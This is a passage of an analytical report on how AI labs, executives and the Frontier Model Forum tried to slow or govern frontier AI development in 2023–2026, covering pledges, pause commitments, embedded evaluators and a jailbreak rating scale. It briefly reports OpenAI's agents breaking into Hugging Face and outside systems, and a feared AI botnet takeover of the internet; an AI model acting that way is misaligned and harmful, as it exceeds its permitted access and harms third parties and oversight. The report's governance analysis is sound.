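Signing the letter does not commit a signatory's employer, however senior the signatory. Pachocki's signature does not oblige OpenAI to delay anything, and a rival could not invoke apparent authority, because the letter contains no promise to rely on. The signatories also made no promises about their own conduct, although a researcher can refuse to work on a training run or resign. One Anthropic researcher did resign with a public warning in September, and Huamani and Chan note that the chief executives' agreement on slowing down came after that.

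Staff concern can also fail to change what a company does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Anthropic's conditional statement in June

Anthropic had made a firmer but conditional statement before the letter. On 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but only once verification systems existed. Those systems had to let developers check that others around the world had really slowed, and prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Slashdot reproduces the passage.

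Anthropic thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The verification systems did not exist in June, so the statement required no immediate change. heise online's *Skynet scenario* reports that Anthropic planned to research these systems and to talk with politicians, civil society and other AI companies.

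Even with perfect verification, conditional promises can leave every lab waiting for the others. Suppose labs A and B each promise to slow down if the other verifiably does. Both keep their word if both slow down, but also if neither does, because neither promise is triggered. A common start date would determine which happens, as would a shared trigger, such as a test result that obliges both labs to slow down at once. Staff can draft either of these, but the companies would have to adopt it.

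Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to take, with its stock market flotation in mind. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same. Its June statement had not promised this, so the delay is some evidence against Marcus's view. But six weeks is much shorter than the pause under discussion in June, so the delay does not settle whether Anthropic would carry out a pause of that kind.

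### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

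Amodei proposed three steps, which differ in who has to agree to them.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in each lab | Each company, on its own | Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Labs in democratic countries, with government support for some forms | SAFA under discussion, no announced limit |
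| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | A US hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would be legally challenging. He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, as Huamani and Chan explain. In his ranking, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

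The second step may not gain as much time as Amodei wants. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also warned that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei puts the lead of American labs at rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, American labs acting together could gain a year at most. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation or a longer lead, and Amodei wants tighter export controls partly to extend that lead.

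### The replies

According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI company formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Ninety minutes after Musk's reply, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis replied in the evening that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

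Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, a commitment that outsiders could later check. He also said the company did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is compatible with Amodei's legal caution, because a lab that acts alone makes no agreement with a competitor. Musk and Hassabis named no measure that their own companies would take.

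David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace frontier development voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. The challenge is useful even to someone who disagrees with Sacks about AI, because a lab that already follows the rule it asks for gives better evidence of sincerity than one that only asks. But it is unreasonable to expect one lab to carry the whole burden of a rule meant mainly to bind everyone.

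In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be permitted to regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that keeps the labs in their current order benefits whichever lab is ahead, which is a reason not to let the leading lab write the limit alone. This concern applies less to embedded evaluators, since they do not hold back the labs behind.

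### Opposition and the White House accord

Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the slowdown. Parekh writes that Huang dissented and that Washington responded by calling it a hoax. Huamani and Chan write that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips labs use to train their models. This does not make his view wrong, and the labs' leaders also have large financial interests.

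On 29 September, Trump hosted the companies in Washington. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Basu, the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

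Seventeen days after the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace, their companies signed an accord whose political message, in Basu's summary, was to press ahead. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can accept audits and also want a slower industry, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Still, the companies themselves signed the accord, whereas only individual employees signed the July letter, and the accord's reported terms do not limit the pace. Sacks, who had challenged the labs to slow down voluntarily, now said that they were accepting responsibility for safety.

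### Evaluators and a common limit

A lab can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. It gives up some secrecy and staff time, but its models are no weaker. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

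METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started before any of these announcements, and a month before Amodei publicly committed to access. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of that share. The finding shows the limits of using evaluators to control the pace of AI, because nothing in the arrangement required Anthropic to slow down when METR found that it had sped up.

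Redactions further weaken the arrangement from a rival's point of view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible precaution, but some of the same information would probably help a rival check that Anthropic is holding back.

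Several labs could get around the problem by using the same evaluator. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies adopted the same rule, METR could in principle report whether each was following it without passing either company's secrets to the other. Their current agreements give METR different terms of access, so staff would first have to agree on what METR may examine and which conclusions neither company can redact.

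A common limit on pace is much harder to adopt than evaluators, because what each lab gives up depends on whether the others comply. The labs would also have to agree on what to limit. In his November essay, Amodei suggests two kinds of limit for a future law. One is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors. The other would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This second limit needs a common measure of capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new one based on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text.

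How much a wait slows research depends on which models researchers can use during it. In Anthropic's own 14-day wait, safety and security staff can use the new model, and capability researchers can carry on with the previous one. The wait therefore delays progress by less than 14 days. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, researchers using the old model do what would have taken w/s days with the new one, so the real delay is w(1 − 1/s) days. The speeds below are invented, and 60 and 90 days are the ends of the range that Amodei recommends.

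| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period slows a lab down only a little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more as self-improvement gets stronger. Executives should therefore find it easier to accept than a fixed delay to every training run.

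Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted almost absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of models will come between the takeoff of full self-improvement and the point when AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends, would add at most 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the extra year or two he thinks would matter.

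Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The steps did require some sacrifice, and the company says it made use of the time. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier in November, rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei disclosed the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any lab that waits six weeks. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Supporting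 guardrails is a much smaller commitment than postponing a training run, however.

### Whether progress slowed by December

Progress did not visibly slow in publicly available models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

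The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI judged that Fable 5.2 beat that trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were advancing quickly in the skills that matter for AI research, and add that those skills were getting harder to measure.

These results provide little evidence about whether the September statements changed anything. A model released in November mostly reflects decisions made before September. Anthropic's main delay is to a model it had not yet begun to train, so any effect on public models should appear some months into 2027. The release pause had also had little time to have an effect. If it covers models like Fable 5.2, it was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it on 30 November.

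The index is also too coarse to detect a delay of this size. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, or 3.2 at twice that rate, and the last record beat the one before it by five points. Anthropic could therefore delay a model by six weeks and still appear to be ahead of the trend. Readers also cannot tell from the index whether the labs would have moved faster without any restraint.

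Later in the release pause, the index could mislead in the opposite direction. Public scores might level off because Anthropic is withholding finished models while its researchers use them to build better ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause could achieve that without slowing the research.

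METR's work inside Anthropic is better suited to the question, because it covered unreleased models as well as public ones. It ended on 29 October, so it mostly provides a baseline from before the delays. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. If METR repeats the exercise in 2027 and finds 1.6, the difference could easily be noise. Only a much larger fall, or a record of which models researchers used and when, would show that Anthropic had slowed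 down.

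## Pledges the companies themselves signed: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Staff in a working group cannot commit their employers, but the leading AI companies themselves made safety pledges to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These pledges are a good test of how much a company's approval adds, and it added less than one might expect. Companies kept their promises unevenly, and the pledges carried no penalty for falling short. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause, which was part of a policy that many other companies had used as a model.

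### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined the following July, which brought the total to 16. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

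- Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders (known as red-teaming).
- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
- Reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.
- Publish what models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests.
- Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
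- Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises limits the pace of development. The introduction mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the numbered promises only require a company to test a model and report on it. A company could keep them all and still release a model that had done badly in testing.

The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could therefore sign without taking on any of the duties tied to particular models. The White House closed this gap for the September signatories by applying those duties to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

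The commitments set no consequences for a company that broke them. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Enforcement came up again in September 2026, when officials were considering whether to give legal force to Trump's voluntary accord, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

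### How the 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The average score was 53%.

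| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had scored by coin flip. The whole team settled the remaining decisions.

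The differences between promises are more informative. Companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated media, although half of them made no audio or image models and so met most of the indicators automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Rewards for reporting flaws averaged 34%, and the protection of model weights only 17%, with 11 companies at zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9% for weights, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.)

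The promise to share information is the closest to what a working group does. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only nine shared some with other companies. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

These scores measure published evidence, not compliance. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. This is a particular problem for the security of model weights, because a detailed public account could help a thief. Other scores overstate compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta's partnerships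 with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also don't establish that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, but doing so is also good marketing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the July group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the promises better.

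All 16 companies had approved the pledges, so a lack of authority cannot explain why one scored 83% and another 13%. Part of the gap probably comes from pledges that did not suit the company, such as a pledge to guard model weights from a firm that mostly does not develop models. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

### The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy

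The next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came much closer to a commitment on pace. Sixteen companies signed it on 21 May 2024 at an online summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American signatories including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, alongside Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East, and Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. Later signatories brought the total to 20.

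At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms of the Seoul text. Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

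That pledge covers training as well as release, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But the company chooses the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose lab A promises to stop if a model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory task, and lab B promises to stop if a model helps novices "significantly". If the share rises from 10% to 25% in a trial, lab A's promise requires it to stop, while lab B can still argue about what "significantly" means.

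The companies also promised to publish frameworks with these details by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 did. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published one when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared that November.

Most of the published frameworks read more like lab B's promise than lab A's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it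 had kept its word, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the Seoul promise.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It paired levels of model capability with the safeguards required at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

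This commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace it through the policy's footnotes. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct them.

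On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It kept its existing safeguards. What remains of the pause is in an appendix about competitors:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it commits to |
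|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

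The table does not cover the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case, which is probably the most common one when labs are only a few months apart. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason, as in the two-lab example, is that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company also cited a political climate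 hostile to regulation, and the need for some safeguards that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers the highest level of security for model weights currently impossible, and says achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Later revisions illustrate this ambiguity. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined annual gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the definition again in July to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress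 does not accelerate.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it used a different baseline from the policy's, so the finding does not establish whether the company has reached this threshold. The result is so close to the threshold that it suggests the decision could depend on the choice of method. Even if Anthropic had clearly crossed the threshold, that alone would not require a pause, because the conditions about competitors would still apply.

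#### The objections

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new transparency measures that came with it. These include regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals, but the company largely sets and grades the goals itself. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should press harder for regulation. Amodei's call for federal legislation in November goes some way towards meeting this objection.

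Williams and Freund came to a fairly positive view because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that it would pause. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but they also recognise that the old wording made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A report that admits to high risk while justifying the release will not provoke the same reaction.

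It is debatable whether the change is compatible with the Seoul commitments, and their text gives no one the power to decide. AGORA's unofficial copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a clause that lets companies' approaches evolve if they explain the changes publicly, which Anthropic did. The clause easily covers a new way of measuring risk, but making restraint depend on competitors is harder to reconcile with the commitments because the promise not to develop or deploy has no such condition.

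#### A delay without a commitment

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. According to Nolan, Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had clarified in April that its policy still left it free to pause whenever it saw fit.

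A pledge to wait matters only when a lab's leaders would rather not wait, and Anthropic's policy offers limited protection then. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The people who had the authority to make the commitment could also remove it. Changing a contract with another lab would have required that lab's consent, and changing a law would have required a legislature's.

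### Authority, wording and penalties

A more senior signature would have done little to help companies keep most of these pledges. Lack of authority is mainly a problem for pledges that depend on someone outside the company. Wang and colleagues note that a company may lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with a government or another company, and no chief executive can order a national security agency to help protect model weights.

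Better wording would have made other pledges easier to check. In the White House text, companies commit to "empowering trust and safety teams", and only Google and Inflection got the point for this. A reader who interpreted "empowering" more loosely might have given it to most of the 16 companies. A promise to let the team veto releases would have been much easier to check. Staff can do this kind of drafting, and SAFA's reported plan to turn earlier pledges into concrete standards would be a sensible use of their time.

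Precise wording makes a breach visible but does not prevent it. The Seoul commitments clearly required signatories to publish a framework, and eight did not. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed on its policy page that it had completed one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. Six months may well have been the better interval, but Anthropic was able to relax a requirement it had missed.

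Companies sometimes keep precise promises without the threat of a penalty. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. Meeting that goal took effort but gave competitors no advantage. A promise to stop training is much more likely to need a penalty because keeping it does give competitors an advantage.

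## The Frontier Model Forum

The White House and Seoul pledges left each company to work out what its promises meant in practice. Since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has given staff of the leading developers a permanent place to work on such questions together. It falls between an informal working group and a formal standards body, because it has a legal identity, a budget and a director, but members do not have to follow what it publishes. Its members have signed an agreement to share information about dangers, but the Forum has set no common limit on how fast they develop AI.

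### Who runs it and who pays

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, the same month they signed the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar non-profits. Its *Our mission* page says that member fees fund it and that it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The report gives no staff numbers, but $3 million would probably pay for a dozen or so specialists and their overheads. The Forum also manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, to which the four founders and several philanthropists gave $12 million for outside research. The fund helped to pay for a 322-question test of practical virology knowledge.

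Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and a board with one representative from each company oversees it. The six people on the board in 2025 included Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and none of them was a chief executive. A board seat lets a policy head help run the Forum but gives them no new power over their employer's training runs.

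The founders originally planned to involve outsiders in the Forum's governance. In their 2023 announcement, *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds, and a 2024 version of *Our mission* repeated the promise. The 2026 version leaves it out, and the annual report doesn't mention an advisory board.

To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publicly acknowledge the risks, support safety research and commit to at least three years of funding.

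### From expert discussion to published framework

The Forum divides its technical work into four streams: biosafety, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The biosafety stream brings together experts from inside and outside the member companies, and their discussions informed three briefs. One of these, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), covers when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Company experts supply much of the knowledge, and the Forum publishes the results after "careful review" (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*).

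A recent method for rating jailbreaks shows more of the process. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had worked on with partners in its security programme, Glasswing. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
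- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

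The Forum had released its own jailbreak rating method by 10 November, when Ferreira (2026) covered it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, lists four categories that closely match Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It does not credit Anthropic's draft, but the draft was probably a starting point.

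Anthropic needed nobody else's approval for its draft. Security experts from the member companies then worked with Forum staff on the common version, which the Forum released. Senior staff at five of the six members, including three people who had been on the Forum's board in 2025, praised it in the announcement. Meta supplied no statement, which could reflect disagreement or just a missed deadline. The announcement records no board vote, no approval by a chief executive and no promise by any company to use the ratings. Outsiders can comment until 21 December, and the Forum will then consult its members on what to change.

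Staff were able to produce a common method within about four months partly because a company that dislikes the ratings can ignore them, so its executives have little reason to hold up the work. A company could later give the ratings consequences, for example by promising to withdraw a model with a jailbreak in the top band until the jailbreak is fixed, but that promise would need sign-off.

The rating method is too new to have had much effect on members' practice. The Forum's older work on safety frameworks offers better evidence of its influence, but there the companies seem mostly to have influenced the Forum. The Forum notes in its report series on these frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023. It did not publish its own first brief on what such frameworks should contain until November 2024.

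The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The companies had also promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, so this is not clear evidence of the Forum's influence. The Forum's reports may have made the frameworks more alike, though that is hard to measure. The reports do not tell members what to adopt. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), for instance, "outlines current approaches" and leaves open how to choose the baseline for measuring a model's added risk.

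### The information-sharing agreement of 2025

In March 2025, all of the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of confidential information about dangers.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or corrupted training data |
| Threats | Signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously |

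Only members can take part, and they may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Suppose lab A tells lab B about a prompt that gets attack instructions out of A's model. B can try the prompt on its own model, block it, and generate training examples to fix the weakness, but it cannot use the information to make its model a better coding product.

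The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it enables members to share information. A lab that finds an embarrassing flaw can therefore probably keep quiet about it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, it arranged briefings on work that members had already published, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks. Staff could discuss published work without a new agreement, but a researcher normally has no authority to give an employer's secrets to a rival. Nor can a researcher at the receiving company promise that all their colleagues will respect the limits on use. Exchanges between competitors can also raise antitrust problems. The companies themselves had to accept the agreement's terms, although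 the announcement does not identify who signed for each.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no examples or figures. Both accounts predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so they do not show whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn its rivals about what its agents had done.

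Labs have reportedly also used the Forum for a more commercial purpose. *Frontier Model Forum*, a page of business advice that relays Bloomberg's reporting, states that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The page is a weak source for the details, but the cooperation is plausible because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards and erodes the leading labs' advantage over Chinese rivals. Each lab benefits from stopping distillation even if the others do little, so it is much easier to cooperate on than a slowdown.

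### What the Forum has done about pace

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026. None has a title about slowing or pausing development, but some address matters that a pacing agreement would have to settle. For example, a May 2024 brief covers how to measure the computing power used in training, and any limit on the size of training runs would require such measurements.

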